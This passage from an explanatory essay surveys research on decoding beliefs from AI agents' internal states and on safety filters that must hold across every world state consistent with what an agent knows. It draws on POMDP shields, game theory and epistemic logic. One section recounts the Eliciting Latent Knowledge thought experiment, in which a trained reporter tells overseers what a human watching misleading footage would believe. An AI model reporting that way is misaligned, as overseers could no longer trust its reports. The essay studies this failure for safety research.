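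A high probe score alone is weaker evidence than it looks. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies transformers trained on the output of interacting agents. Its probes reached an $R^2$ of at least 0.83 on the untrained network and at least 0.998 after training. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show why the interventions matter. Balcells and colleagues chose processes whose beliefs have a distinctive shape, and leave open whether the belief affects predictions beyond the next letter.

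The evidence is weaker for text closer to natural language. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary text while pushing its activations in one of eight directions at each word fragment. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one usually stayed the same but occasionally switched to a neighbour. A small transformer trained on this text carried some information about the probability of each direction, with an $R^2$ of 0.49 at the best layer. A control model trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere reached 0.41, so only a small part of the score reflects learning the ring structure.

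Jerpelea's experiment also shows how much a decoder can lose by returning only the most probable state. The probe's top choice was the true direction 57.7% of the time. Even an ideal observer, who knew the switching rule and the exact effect of each push, would have picked the true direction only 76.2% of the time. A full list of probabilities would have shown which answers were doubtful.

Ordinary text has no planted variable, so there is no known true belief to compare a decoded one with. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that might encode a mixture of possibilities. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, the mixture predicted the next word better than any single feature in at least one of two tests. Deliberately changing the activations gave supporting evidence for only one of those five. Levinson calls the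 findings preliminary.

### Beliefs that leave something out

A network that represents probabilities may still not represent the full joint distribution. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on processes made of five independent parts. A full joint belief would have taken 242 dimensions, but the networks used about 10, with a separate belief for each part. Separate beliefs lose nothing if the parts remain independent once the observer has seen the symbols, but otherwise they leave out the correlations between parts. In that case, the networks still learned separate beliefs first and moved away from them only gradually, as further training rewarded better predictions.

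According to the notice, exactly one branch at the fork is closed, so the states of the two branches are correlated. Suppose the internal state holds a separate belief about each branch, with a 50% chance that it's closed. Multiplying these beliefs gives a 25% chance that both branches are open and a 25% chance that both are closed, but the notice rules out both cases. Even a decoder that returns a distribution can therefore include states outside the consistent set if it works from these separate beliefs.

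The uncertainty in an internal state can also change while its mean barely moves. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model a long list of random numbers that averaged 300 and then abruptly averaged 700. The mean of the model's predictions soon moved to 700, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to the right value. A decoder that returned only the mean would have shown a completed change while the model's predictions were still unusually uncertain.

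Sarfati and colleagues also tried to move the model's belief to a mean of 500 by shifting its activations halfway from those for a mean of 300 to those for 700. The resulting belief was centred on 500 but much too wide, because the activations for different means lie on a curve and the halfway point is off it. So averaging two internal states doesn't reliably give the internal state for the average, just as averaging two possible barrier positions may give a place where no barrier could be.

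*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect capable agents to keep some of this information. It considers agents that bet on the outcomes of actions. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but an outcome has a 75% chance after one and a 25% chance after the other. An agent with the same memory after both must bet the same way. If it always bets that the outcome will happen, it wins 75% of its bets after the first history and 25% after the second, whereas the right bets would win 75% after each. Nayebi's bound implies that any such agent loses at least a third of the success it could have had, averaged over the two histories. An agent that does better must have a different memory after each history.

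The theorem covers only differences that change which bet is best. If the chances were 90% and 60%, the same bet would be best in both cases, and the agent could treat them alike without losing anything.

### Several readings of the same internal state

Nayebi also proves that an agent's bets don't always determine its probabilities. Two environments can have the same best bet on every question but different probabilities. Offering the agent a choice between the bet and a lottery with known odds solves this problem. An agent that prefers the bet to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% one puts the chance of winning the bet between those figures. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the root-mean-square error is at most 5 percentage points. This method decodes the agent's predictions about future observations from its behaviour, without opening the network, but it doesn't identify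 the hidden states of the world behind those predictions.

Shai and colleagues (2024) point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate exactly the same sequences, so the data don't determine a single set of hidden states. They expect networks to learn beliefs over the states of a minimal model, the one with no superfluous states. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a Vat*, reach a similar conclusion for agents that also act. Many world models fit everything such an agent can do and observe, but the beliefs of ideal predictors all reduce to the same minimal form, whichever model they start from.

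It can matter for safety which of these models is right, even though it makes no difference for prediction, because the failure set is defined in terms of states of the world. Two models of the shopping agent's surroundings may predict the same web pages while one puts the user's balance at $2,300 and the other at $1,900, and only the second is a failure.

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) gives conditions under which we can interpret a machine's states as beliefs. The interpretation requires a model of the hidden world and a map from the machine's states to beliefs about that world. The map must be consistent, meaning that when an input changes the machine's state, the new belief is the one that Bayes' rule gives from the old belief and the input.

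More than one reading can pass this test. For example, a machine might have one bit of memory, which becomes 1 after a high tone and 0 after a low one. If a high tone means that the left branch is closed, then 1 means "left closed". If it means that the right branch is closed, then 1 means "right closed", and the updates are just as consistent. The machine's internal workings don't determine which reading is correct, because that depends on what causes the tones. The designers have to supply that information, usually as labels for the training data.

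### A decoder that learns what people would believe

Labels show which answer is correct only for the cases they cover. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how this can go wrong when the labels come from people. In its thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what the security cameras will show. The model's internal state may well contain the fact that a thief has taken the diamond and left a picture of it in front of the camera. The designers train a second network, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from that internal state, using cases in which people are sure of the answer.

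Two different reporters do equally well on those cases. One translates what the internal state implies about the diamond. The other works out what a person watching the camera footage would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when the footage misleads people, which is when the answer matters most. Training may even favour the second reporter, because human reasoning stays the same as the AI improves, while the internal state that the first has to translate may become more complicated. Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for training methods that would always produce the first kind, and describe ways their proposals could fail. Their argument concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often ordinary training produces the second kind.

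At the fork, the designers might label recorded drives by watching the camera footage, while the agent also has a radar. If a parked lorry hides the barrier from the camera but the radar detects the barrier, the agent's internal state implies that the left branch is closed. A decoder of the second kind returns "open", because a person watching the footage would see a clear road. The decoder returns the wrong state even though the agent is certain.

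### What one state cannot convey

Suppose that nothing misleads the decoder and that it returns the most probable state. One agent has read a sign saying that the left branch is closed. Another has read only that one branch is closed, and its training data make the left slightly more likely, at 51%. The decoder returns −2 m for both, so a safety filter that receives only this number has to treat the two agents alike.

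A single estimate can mislead even with an error bar. For the second agent, the mean is about 0 m and the standard deviation about 2 m. A designer who reads these two numbers as a bell curve would conclude that the barrier has a 68% chance of being within 2 m of the centre and is most likely on the traffic island, where it never is. To convey what the second agent's internal state implies, the decoder has to return both positions, with or without their probabilities.

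## How does safety for one estimate differ from safety for every consistent state?

$S(z)$ is the set of world states consistent with an internal state $z$, and $\mathcal{D}(z)$ is the single estimate, as before. In this notation, the two safety requirements look almost the same.

| | Single-estimate safety | All-states safety |
|---|---|---|
| At one moment | $\mathcal{D}(z) \notin F$ | $S(z) \cap F = \varnothing$ |
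| For all future time | Some policy keeps $\mathcal{D}(z_\tau)$ outside $F$ at every later $\tau$ | Some policy keeps every state in $S(z_\tau)$ outside $F$ at every later $\tau$ |

An agent that meets the all-states requirement knows that it is safe, if knowing a claim means that the claim is true in every world the agent can't rule out.

### When one requirement implies the other

If the estimate always belongs to the consistent set $S(z)$, all-states safety implies single-estimate safety, because when no state in the set is a failure, the estimate can't be one either. Similarly, a policy that keeps the whole set outside $F$ at every step also keeps the estimate outside $F$ at every step.

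An estimate can be safe even when some consistent states are not. The shopping agent's estimate of $2,300 passes, but its possible balances range from $1,900 to $2,700, and some are below the $2,000 cost of living.

If the estimate can fall outside the set of consistent states, neither requirement implies the other. A decoder trained on richer customers might return $2,800, which is safe, even though the set contains failures. In the false alarm after the fork, by contrast, the car is safe in both branches, but the mean of its two possible positions is on the traffic island.

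The two requirements are equivalent at a given moment if the estimate is the state in $S(z)$ with the lowest safety margin, because that margin is zero or more exactly when every other state's margin is. But a decoder has to search the whole set to find this state, so using it as the estimate saves no work.

New information also affects the two requirements differently. Suppose the shopping agent, whose decoder returns the midpoint of the range, finds a receipt for a bill that the user paid on Monday. The range shrinks to $1,900 to $2,050, and the midpoint falls from $2,300 to $1,975. Reading the receipt doesn't change the bank balance, but single-estimate safety goes from satisfied to violated. An observation can't cause this change in all-states safety because it only removes states from the consistent set. If the larger set contained no failure, the smaller one doesn't either.

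### One action has to work in every state

To ensure all-states safety, it is not enough to check that every state in the consistent set $S(z)$ belongs to the safe set for a car that knows the world state. A designer might use this check as a shortcut because engineers often already have that safe set.

Suppose the car is 30 m from the fork at 20 m/s, and its agent will learn nothing more before reaching it. The car needs 40 m to stop, so it has to take one of the branches. The states $s_L$ (left branch blocked) and $s_R$ (right branch blocked) both belong to the known-state safe set, because an agent that knows which branch is blocked can take the other. Both states pass the designer's check, but whichever branch the agent picks, the car hits the barrier in one of them.

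The designer has checked that

$$\forall s \in S(z)\ \ \exists \pi:\ \pi \text{ avoids failure from } s,$$

when the agent needs

$$\exists \pi\ \ \forall s \in S(z):\ \pi \text{ avoids failure from } s.$$

A policy that works in every state also works in each of them, so the condition the agent needs implies the one the designer checked. The converse fails because the designer's condition lets the policy depend on $s$, which the agent can't see. The agent must choose the same action in all states that share an internal state. A single-estimate planner also fails here, after checking only one state. Its decoder returns $s_L$, and it finds that going right is safe there but never checks $s_R$.

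*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) proves that if one policy succeeds when the agent's consistent set is $b$ and another succeeds when it is $b'$, then a single policy succeeds in both cases. This holds because the agent can tell which of the two sets it has and act accordingly. The paper points out that the same is not true of individual states, because the agent can't look up which state it is in.

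### What the agent will find out in time

Whether the car at the fork may drive on depends on when its agent will learn which branch is blocked.

| The agent learns the blocked branch | What safety in both states requires |
|---|---|
| It already knows | Choose the open branch by 15 m |
| From a sensor certain to reveal it at 25 m | Drive on, then choose by 15 m |
| From a sensor certain to reveal it at 10 m | Start braking by 40 m |
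| Never | Start braking by 40 m |

With the 25 m sensor, the car can pass the 40 m mark at full speed, although it can no longer stop, because the reading arrives 10 m before the last point at which it can choose a branch. That leaves half a second to steer. With the 10 m sensor, a car at full speed reaches the 15 m mark with both states still possible, so the reading comes too late. The car has to keep the option of stopping, which means braking from 40 m. It then passes the 10 m mark at 10 m/s. From there it can finish stopping, or take the open branch if it can still turn at that speed.

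In the last three rows, the car is at 30 m and full speed, with the same consistent set $\{s_L, s_R\}$ and the same failure set. But the car is safe with the 25 m sensor and unsafe without it, so no test based only on the present consistent set can get both cases right. The designer has to judge whole policies, which map each future internal state to an action, against every observation that could arrive. For example, "Drive on, and at 25 m take the branch that the sensor shows to be open" is a single policy that works in both $s_L$ and $s_R$, although it steers right in one and left in the other.

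The sensor has to work every time. If it fails once in a hundred approaches, the car can arrive at 25 m with no reading and no room to stop, so all-states safety requires the car to brake by 40 m as if it had no sensor. A fallible sensor is still useful if its reading is due before the car reaches 40 m, because the car can drive on if the reading comes and still has room to brake if it doesn't.

A planner that treats its estimate as the truth gives the same answer in every row of the table. It assumes it already knows the branch, so it approves driving on at 30 m whether a sensor will report at 25 m, at 10 m or never. For the same reason, it assigns no value to an action that only provides information, such as moving to the outer lane to look round the bend.

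A maze example from Junges and colleagues shows how an agent can gather information first when no single move leads towards the goal from every position it might be in. Three corridors lead down from a passage. The goal is at the bottom of the middle corridor, and the agent must never reach the bottom of the outer two. Halfway down, the corridors look the same. An agent there should go down if it is in the middle corridor and up if it is in an outer one. Going up is safe in all three, and the walls at the top differ, so the agent learns where it is and can then walk to the middle corridor and go down to the goal.

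The agent needs memory to do this, because halfway down the middle corridor it gets the same observation as in the outer ones. If it acted on that observation alone, it would have to go up again. But its consistent set now contains one corridor instead of three.

### The worst case and the average

The minimax safety value function, which Pandya and colleagues mention for the set-valued case, extends the value function of the single-estimate case, $\max_\pi \min_t \ell_F(s_t)$, with two more minimisations:

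$$V(z_0) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{s_0 \in S(z_0)}\ \min_{w}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell_F(s_t).$$

$w$ stands for all the disturbances and sensor errors the designers allow for. The agent commits to a policy, and the value is the margin at the worst moment, under the worst disturbances, from the worst starting state that fits its information. If $V(z_0)$ is zero or more, one policy avoids failure in every case. The maximum over policies has to come before the minimum over $s_0$, because reversing the order would allow a different policy for each state, and the car at 30 m with no sensor would look safe again.

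Designers can compute the same value one step at a time, over consistent sets:

$$V(S) = \min\Big\{ \min_{s \in S} \ell_F(s),\ \ \max_{a}\ \min_{o}\ V(S_{a,o}) \Big\}.$$

The set $S_{a,o}$ contains the states that remain possible after action $a$ and observation $o$. The agent chooses the action before it receives the observation, so the maximum over actions comes before the minimum over observations.

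The equation that Pandya and colleagues work with has a different form:

$$V(z) = \max_{a}\ \min\big\{ \ell_F(s_+),\ \mathbb{E}_{o_+, s_+}\big[ V(z_+) \big] \big\},$$

where $s_+$, $o_+$ and $z_+$ are the next world state, observation and internal state. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average weighted by probability. So although they describe the decoder as returning one state, this equation does allow for several possible next states. It takes their average where the minimax equation takes their minimum.

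The choice between averaging and minimax can decide whether an action counts as safe. Suppose that after some action the value will be +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. The average is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4, so the action can count as safe under the averaging equation, even though one time in ten it leaves the agent in a situation where it can't avoid failure. The minimax value is −5, so the action is unsafe under the minimax equation.

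The average also depends on how the designers scale the margin. If the margin is $m$ when things go well and $-k$ when they don't, the average stays at zero or above as long as the probability of failure is at most $m/(m+k)$. For +1 and −5, that limit is one in six. If the margin is instead the distance to the nearest obstacle, with 40 m on an open road and −1 m after a collision, the average is positive even if the car crashes 97% of the time.

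An action can pass on average and fail in the worst case, but any action that passes in the worst case also passes on average, because the minimum of a set of numbers is never larger than their average. Designers who find the worst-case test too strict can cap the probability of failure instead, but requiring a safe average margin does not cap that probability.

In training, Pandya and colleagues use a version of the equation with no explicit average, and the network learns from one simulated outcome at a time. If it learns by squared error, as is usual for this kind of training, it still learns the mean whenever the same internal state and action lead to different outcomes. The average and the minimum are the same when nothing important is hidden or random, so this probably matters little in their driving task, where the text that the agent reads gives the car's position, its heading and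 the distances to the obstacles.

Bajcsy and Fisac's 2024 framework mixes the two approaches. Its equation takes the minimum over everything the human might do, within assumed bounds, and the average over what the AI might observe. It therefore gives full weight to a reckless driver in the next lane but weights an unlucky sensor reading by its probability. Their definition of the safe set requires that the internal state never enter the failure set. If observations are random, a value of zero or more doesn't guarantee this.

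### A game played over sets

By the 1980s, computer scientists knew how to compute the worst case exactly for worlds with finitely many states. Reif (1984), in *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information*, studied games in which each player can keep part of the position private. A safety problem is such a game if the agent is one player and the world is the other. The world picks whatever outcome is worst for the agent, and the agent sees only its observations.

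The method, now called the subset construction, replaces the game with one in which nothing is hidden. Each position in the new game is the set of world states that fit what the agent has seen. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007) define its moves in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*. From a set $S$, the agent picks an action and the world picks an observation. The new position is the consistent set after the update that LaValle and Witsenhausen describe.

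Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the agent can guarantee a win in the original game exactly when it can guarantee one in the game over sets. For safety, suppose the agent has a strategy that keeps the set free of failures. If the agent tracks its set and follows that strategy in the original game, it never fails, because the true state is always in the set. Conversely, if a strategy can lead to a set that contains a failure, the same strategy can fail in the original game, because every state in a set can be reached through some course of events with the same observations.

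Ordinary methods apply to the new game. The designer starts with the collection of all sets that contain no failure, then repeatedly deletes every set from which each available action could lead, after some observation, to a set outside the collection, until nothing changes. The remaining sets are the safe ones. At the fork without a sensor, the pair $\{s_L, s_R\}$ at 15 m is deleted first, because each branch leads to a collision in one of the two states. The pair at 30 m is deleted next, because driving on leads to the pair at 15 m and braking no longer stops the car in time. The pair at 50 m remains, because braking from there stops the car in time. If the designer adds a sensor at 25 m, driving on from 30 m leads to $\{s_L\}$ or $\{s_R\}$. Neither is deleted, so the pair at 30 m also remains.

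The construction works only if the available actions don't depend on what is hidden. *On Reif's algorithm for games of incomplete information* (2015), a researcher's blog post, gives a counterexample. Two positions look the same to the agent, but the only move in one leads to a win and the only move in the other leads to a loss. The algorithm groups the two positions, picks the winning move and reports that the agent can win, although that move may not exist in the agent's actual position. Reif's definitions exclude such games, and Junges and colleagues also assume that the same actions are available in states with the same observation. A designer who models a web shop would have to let the agent press "buy" in every state and treat "the payment fails" as one of the outcomes.

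Papers also differ in whether they assume the agent can observe a failure. *Controllers with Minimal Observation Power (Application to Timed Systems)* (2012) solves safety games using the same kind of sets and assumes that the agent can observe whether it has lost. That assumption doesn't hold for the shopping agent, which can't see the user's balance. Junges and colleagues don't make this assumption. They count a set as a failure if any state in it is a failure, as all-states safety requires.

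For some goals, the agent needs more than the set of possible states. Chatterjee and colleagues give a game in which the agent has to guess a hidden state and may try again after a wrong guess. If the agent follows a fixed rule, an opponent who knows the rule can make every guess wrong, but an agent that flips a coin is right half the time, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (2011) shows that in some games where the agent must reach a target and chance also plays a part, an agent that doesn't randomise has to remember more than its set of possible states. Pure safety requires neither randomising nor this extra memory. One failure is final, so flipping a coin gives the agent no advantage, and at the fork it would cause a crash in half of all approaches.

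### Shields

A planner can use the safe sets to restrict an agent that learns or plans by some other method. According to *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014), a strategy that reaches its goal with probability 1 must never take an action that could lead from a winning set to a losing one. Junges and colleagues use this rule to build a shield, a safety filter that tracks the agent's consistent set while the agent runs and blocks every action that might lead from a safe set to an unsafe one. The agent can choose freely among the remaining actions.

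The shield needs only a list of the transitions that can happen, not their probabilities. Such a list is much easier to supply than the exact dynamics that a belief state requires. For the requirement to avoid failure, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that the guarantee still holds if the list includes transitions that never happen. These extra transitions only make the shield more cautious, but leaving out one that does happen can break the guarantee.

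Carr and colleagues also tested whether the consistent set is enough without the shield. They trained reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, on several tasks where the agent sees only part of the world. Some agents received the set as an additional input and others had a shield. The agents with the set and no shield still took unsafe actions during training, and an unshielded agent sometimes did so even afterwards. Carr and colleagues explain that the set summarises the past, while avoiding failure requires reasoning about the future. The set helped the agents learn, but less than the shield did.

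In several of the test worlds that Junges and colleagues built, an agent does better if it looks before acting. In one, it has to collect a valuable rock and avoid a dangerous one, which it can tell apart only by sampling a rock from an adjacent square. In another, a robot fleeing a faster pursuer can give up a move to scan the whole grid. The shield's designers don't have to program these precautions. Until the agent has sampled the rock, the set of states consistent with its observations includes one in which picking up the rock is a failure, so the shield blocks the pick-up and leaves sampling available.

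### How many sets there are

A world with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets of states, which is 1,023 for ten states and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. If nothing is hidden, an algorithm can decide whether the agent can guarantee reaching a goal in time polynomial in the size of the world. Chatterjee and colleagues note that the same question with hidden states is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it needs exponential time in the worst cases. Junges and colleagues give the same classification for reaching a goal while avoiding failures in a POMDP, where the agent may need memory exponential in the number of states. Reif's results give doubly exponential time, because a few lines of rules can describe a game with exponentially many positions.

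If an agent is safe with a set $S$, it is also safe with every smaller set inside $S$, since it can follow the same policy. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore store only the largest safe sets, a collection called an antichain, and compute with those alone. At the fork, an algorithm that stores the pair at 50 m doesn't need to store $\{s_L\}$ or $\{s_R\}$ at that distance.

Junges and colleagues tested how the number of sets affects the analysis in 12 grid worlds, using one laptop core and limits of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. The largest version of the rock task has 816 states and about $7.7 \times 10^{25}$ sets. A world with only 65 states, in which a robot can't see the obstacles, has about $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ sets. Standard software that analyses the game over sets finished 3 of the worlds. Their own method, which first looks for simple policies and then adds to the safe sets it finds,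 finished all 12, the slowest in under 13 minutes. It can miss some safe sets but never includes an unsafe one, and they report that it found as many safe sets as the exact method on these benchmarks.

These worlds are small and have finitely many states. Nobody can list the sets of roads that a language-model agent's internal state might correspond to. For such systems, engineers instead use a simple shape that contains the exact set, as Schweppe did with ellipsoids.

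### A drone, a gate and three checks

In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared checking a single state with checking a set of states, for a safety filter that works on a learned internal state. Their simulated drone carries a load on a 0.8 m rod and has to fly through a 1.2 m by 1.2 m gate without the drone or the load touching the frame. An encoder compresses the sixteen numbers that describe its state, including the swing of the load, to eight.

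Three certificates cover the vertical clearance, the sideways clearance and the energy of the swing. Each is a linear function of those eight numbers that should be zero or more as long as the drone is safe. Fifty times a second, the filter makes the smallest change to the drone's planned acceleration that satisfies a condition on each certificate.

Wu and colleagues ran the filter in three versions. The point version evaluates each certificate at the estimated state. The set version draws a box around the estimate, with a half-width of 0.05 for positions and speeds and 0.02 for angles and rates of turn, and passes the whole box through the encoder. This gives a shape certain to contain the internal state for every state in the box, and the filter uses each certificate's lowest value on that shape. The third version subtracts 0.031, the average gap between the point and set values over all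 certificates and times, from the point value.

From five starting situations, the set version got through the gate every time, the fixed-margin version twice and the point version once. In one of the difficult runs, the point version still indicated safety 0.52 s into the flight, when the set version already indicated danger, and the load hit the gate at 1.32 s. The set version's whole calculation took 0.92 ms of the 20 ms available at each step.

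Wu and colleagues counted 3,324 certificate evaluations over the five situations. The result was "safe" in 1,612 of them (48.5%) for the point version and in 1,477 (44.4%) for the set version. The difference is 135 evaluations in which the estimate passed but some state in the box failed, so about one in twelve of the point version's "safe" results didn't hold for the whole box. These 135 cases were spread very unevenly across the three certificates.

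| Certificate | Average gap between point and set | Largest gap | Point passes, set fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical clearance | 0.070 | 0.094 | 119 |
| Sideways clearance | 0.017 | 0.024 | 16 |
| Swing energy | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0 |

The fixed margin of 0.031 was less than half of the average gap for vertical clearance and about five times the gap for swing energy. It was therefore too lenient for clearance, where the danger was, and needlessly strict for swing energy. A fairer comparison would have used a separate margin for each certificate, equal to its largest gap. On the recorded flights, such margins would have caught all 135 cases without any set calculation, though they would have been more cautious than necessary at most moments. Wu and colleagues argue against separate margins for that reason but report no test of them.

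Five simulated runs is a small sample, and the set version has no formal guarantee yet. The theorem that would transfer the certificates to the real drone applies only if the learned model predicts the next internal state accurately enough. When Wu and colleagues put the model's measured error into the theorem, the margins were negative for all three certificates.

The set in this experiment is also easier to handle than the one at the fork. It is a small box around a good estimate, and the filter redraws it at the same size at every step, without using the history to narrow it. At the fork, the two possible states are far apart, and no state between them is possible. A box that contained both barrier positions would also contain every position in between, including the one on the traffic island.

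## Does safety in every consistent state amount to knowing that one is safe?

Logicians define "know" in a way that comes very close to safety in every consistent state. In his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed that a person knows a claim if it is true in every possible world (every complete way things could be) compatible with the person's information.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Zoe wants to feed the hen in her yard, but only if there is no dog. She can hear the yard but can't see it. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. In fact there is a hen and no dog, but Zoe can't tell this world from one with both animals. She knows there is a hen, since both worlds contain one, but not whether there is a dog, since only one world contains a dog. If she guesses that there is no dog, her guess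 is correct but isn't knowledge.

### Knowledge as a property of the internal state

Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, applies this definition to machines, using a model from a 1995 book he wrote with Fagin, Halpern and Vardi. In this model, each agent has a local state, the information it can use to choose its actions. Designers specify a set of runs, the possible histories of the whole system. An agent knows a fact if, in every run, the fact is true whenever the agent has the local state it has now.

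If the local state is $z$, the world states at those moments make up the consistent set $S(z)$. Writing $K$ for "the agent knows that",

$$K(s \notin F) \iff S(z) \cap F = \varnothing .$$

The right-hand side is all-states safety at one moment, so the two match exactly. Future safety requires a single policy that the agent knows will avoid failure. The agent without a sensor has no such policy at 30 m from the fork, because it knows that one branch is open but not which one.

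Single-estimate safety corresponds to belief. Hintikka defined belief in the same way as knowledge, but with the worlds compatible with what the person believes. A decoder that returns one state leaves only one such world, so single-estimate safety means that the agent's beliefs imply safety, and the agent has an opinion about everything. If the decoder returns $s_L$, the agent believes that the left branch is closed, although it has no information about which side is closed.

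An agent can't know something false under this definition, because the actual world is always among the worlds the agent can't distinguish from it. The agent can still believe something false, because the worlds that fit its beliefs need not include the actual one.

Whether the car is safe depends on $s$, but whether the agent knows that the car is safe depends only on $z$. A filter that receives only $z$ can therefore, in principle, check whether the agent knows the car is safe, even when it can't check whether the car is safe.

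### Why a rule about the world requires knowledge

Moses proves a theorem that he calls the knowledge of preconditions principle. If an agent performs an action only when some condition holds, then it performs the action only when it knows the condition holds.

Suppose the car may enter the right branch only if that branch is open, and the agent enters it without knowing that it is open. By the definition of knowledge, there is a moment in some run when the agent has the same internal state but the right branch is closed. The agent chooses its action from its internal state, so it enters the right branch at that moment too, and breaks the rule. An agent that follows the rule in every run must therefore know, whenever it enters the right branch, that the branch is open.

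The proof assumes that the same internal state always leads to the same action. This isn't strictly true of language models, which often sample their outputs at random. But if the agent has some chance of entering the right branch from $z$, it has the same chance in every state that shares $z$, including those where the branch is closed. In those states it can break the rule, though it may happen not to.

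The rule doesn't have to mention knowledge. Moses describes a bank whose cash machines may pay only customers with good credit. A machine that has lost contact with the bank refuses a customer who has plenty of money. It has to refuse, because its internal state would be the same if her account were empty. The same theorem applies to a single-estimate agent. If it never enters a closed branch in any run, then any branch it enters is open in every consistent state, even if its designers checked only one of those states.

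Moses concludes that designers have to ensure both that the agent receives the necessary information and that it detects that it has received it. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* (2024) builds traffic rules in this way. Each vehicle goes if it knows that it is at the front of its lane and that a shared policy allows its move, and otherwise it waits. If the policy is correct, the vehicles are safe. Conversely, every protocol that meets the paper's requirements, including safety, has this form for some policy.

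### Knowledge relative to a list of runs

The set $S(z)$ in the definition always contains the true state, but the set a filter computes may not, for example if a lorry moves faster than the designers allowed for. If the computed set then contains no failure, the agent only believes it is safe, as a single-estimate agent does, except that it considers several states possible instead of one.

What an agent knows depends on which runs the designers list. In an example from Moses, one agent sends another a message, which arrives a moment later. If every message in every run arrives that quickly, the sender knows that the message has arrived. If some runs contain lost messages, the sender doesn't know, although the actual history is the same. An agent that has read "left branch closed" knows that the right branch is open if exactly one branch is closed in every run. If the designers add one run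 in which a second crew also closes the right branch, the agent no longer knows this.

Standard epistemic logic also starts from a fixed list of basic claims and assumes the list is complete, so, like set-membership estimation, it can't represent a danger that nobody listed.

Another problem is that an agent may know something, in this sense, without being able to work it out. Under Moses's definition, an outside observer ascribes the knowledge and the agent doesn't have to compute anything, so even a lamp switch in the off position counts as knowing that the lamp isn't lit. Suppose the shopping agent's window contains the user's opening balance and all 400 transactions since then. Only one current balance is consistent with these, so the agent knows it, even if the language model adds up the figures wrongly. Logicians call this idealisation logical omniscience.

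Every consistent state can therefore be safe even when no filter can establish this. Engineers accept this when they replace the exact set of consistent states with a larger, simpler shape, such as Schweppe's ellipsoid. If that shape contains a failure state, the agent may still know that it is safe, but the filter can't establish that.

### Which possibilities can be ignored?

Almost any action fails in some imaginable state. Someone may have swapped the road signs as a prank, or the brakes may have failed since the agent last used them. If designers include all such cases, even braking at 50 m isn't safe in every state. Sceptics in philosophy argue in the same way that if knowledge requires ruling out every possibility of error, people know almost nothing.

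Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, agrees that knowledge must be infallible but restricts which possibilities count. On his definition, a person knows a claim if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which the claim is false, except those "that we are properly ignoring". The evidence eliminates a possibility if the person's experience and memory would have been different in it. The possibilities that the evidence does not eliminate form a fiber, with experience and memory in place of $z$.

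Under some of his rules, there are possibilities that nobody may ignore. The actual situation is always relevant, even if nobody could have suspected it. If a crew has moved the barrier, the agent that relies on the old notice doesn't know which branch is open, however reasonable its assumptions were. A possibility is also relevant if it deserves a high enough degree of belief, and when an error would be disastrous, even a low degree can be high enough. Jurors may ignore the possibility that a well-trained dog fired the fatal shot, unless the victim's mortal enemy was the world's greatest dog trainer. Possibilities that saliently resemble a relevant one are relevant too.

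Other rules give permissions that particular circumstances can override. People may usually assume that perception, memory and testimony are working, and may share the normal assumptions of those around them.

Engineers write their assumptions down in an operational design domain, which specifies the conditions, and the behaviour of others, under which a system should operate safely. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of aircraft collision avoidance, where the domain limits the thrust and angle of attack each aircraft can use. For AI systems that interact with people, they propose a bound on what the person might do. The bound could allow every possible action or exclude reckless ones, such as a harmful action by someone aware of the consequences.

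The strongest guarantee then has the form "if the assumptions hold, failure is impossible". A sceptic can accept this because it leaves open whether the assumptions hold. But designers can make such a guarantee easy to obtain by excluding the difficult cases. Lewis's rules suggest a way to test these exclusions. For example, designers who consider a stalled lorry relevant have no good reason to exclude a stalled bus.

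The knowledge of preconditions principle also applies to the domain itself. Suppose the car is allowed to drive itself only when there is no black ice. To comply in every run, the agent has to know that there is no ice, but its camera can't detect it. Unless something else supplies the information, such as an operator who suspends the service in freezing weather, compliance depends on luck.

Lewis and the engineers disagree about whether mentioning a far-fetched possibility makes it relevant. Lewis thinks it does for as long as people are discussing it, because they are attending to the possibility and so not ignoring it. On his view, someone who reads a list of excluded cases makes all of them relevant by attending to them. His opponents reply that if people could properly have ignored a possibility, talking about it doesn't make it relevant, and Lewis calls this disagreement a standoff.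 The opponents' view suits safety engineering better, since whether a car should brake doesn't depend on whether someone at a design meeting has mentioned pranksters.

On Lewis's account, whether the agent knows it is safe depends on which possibilities the people discussing it ignore, and the agent's own assumptions don't settle the question. Piazza and Dolcini (2020) restate his definition to make explicit that whether someone counts as "knowing" depends on the context in which a speaker uses the word. A designer could therefore be correct in saying that the agent knows the right branch is open, while a regulator who takes more possibilities seriously could be correct in denying it. The two would do better to compare the possibilities they are considering than to argue about the word.

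### Is a high probability enough?

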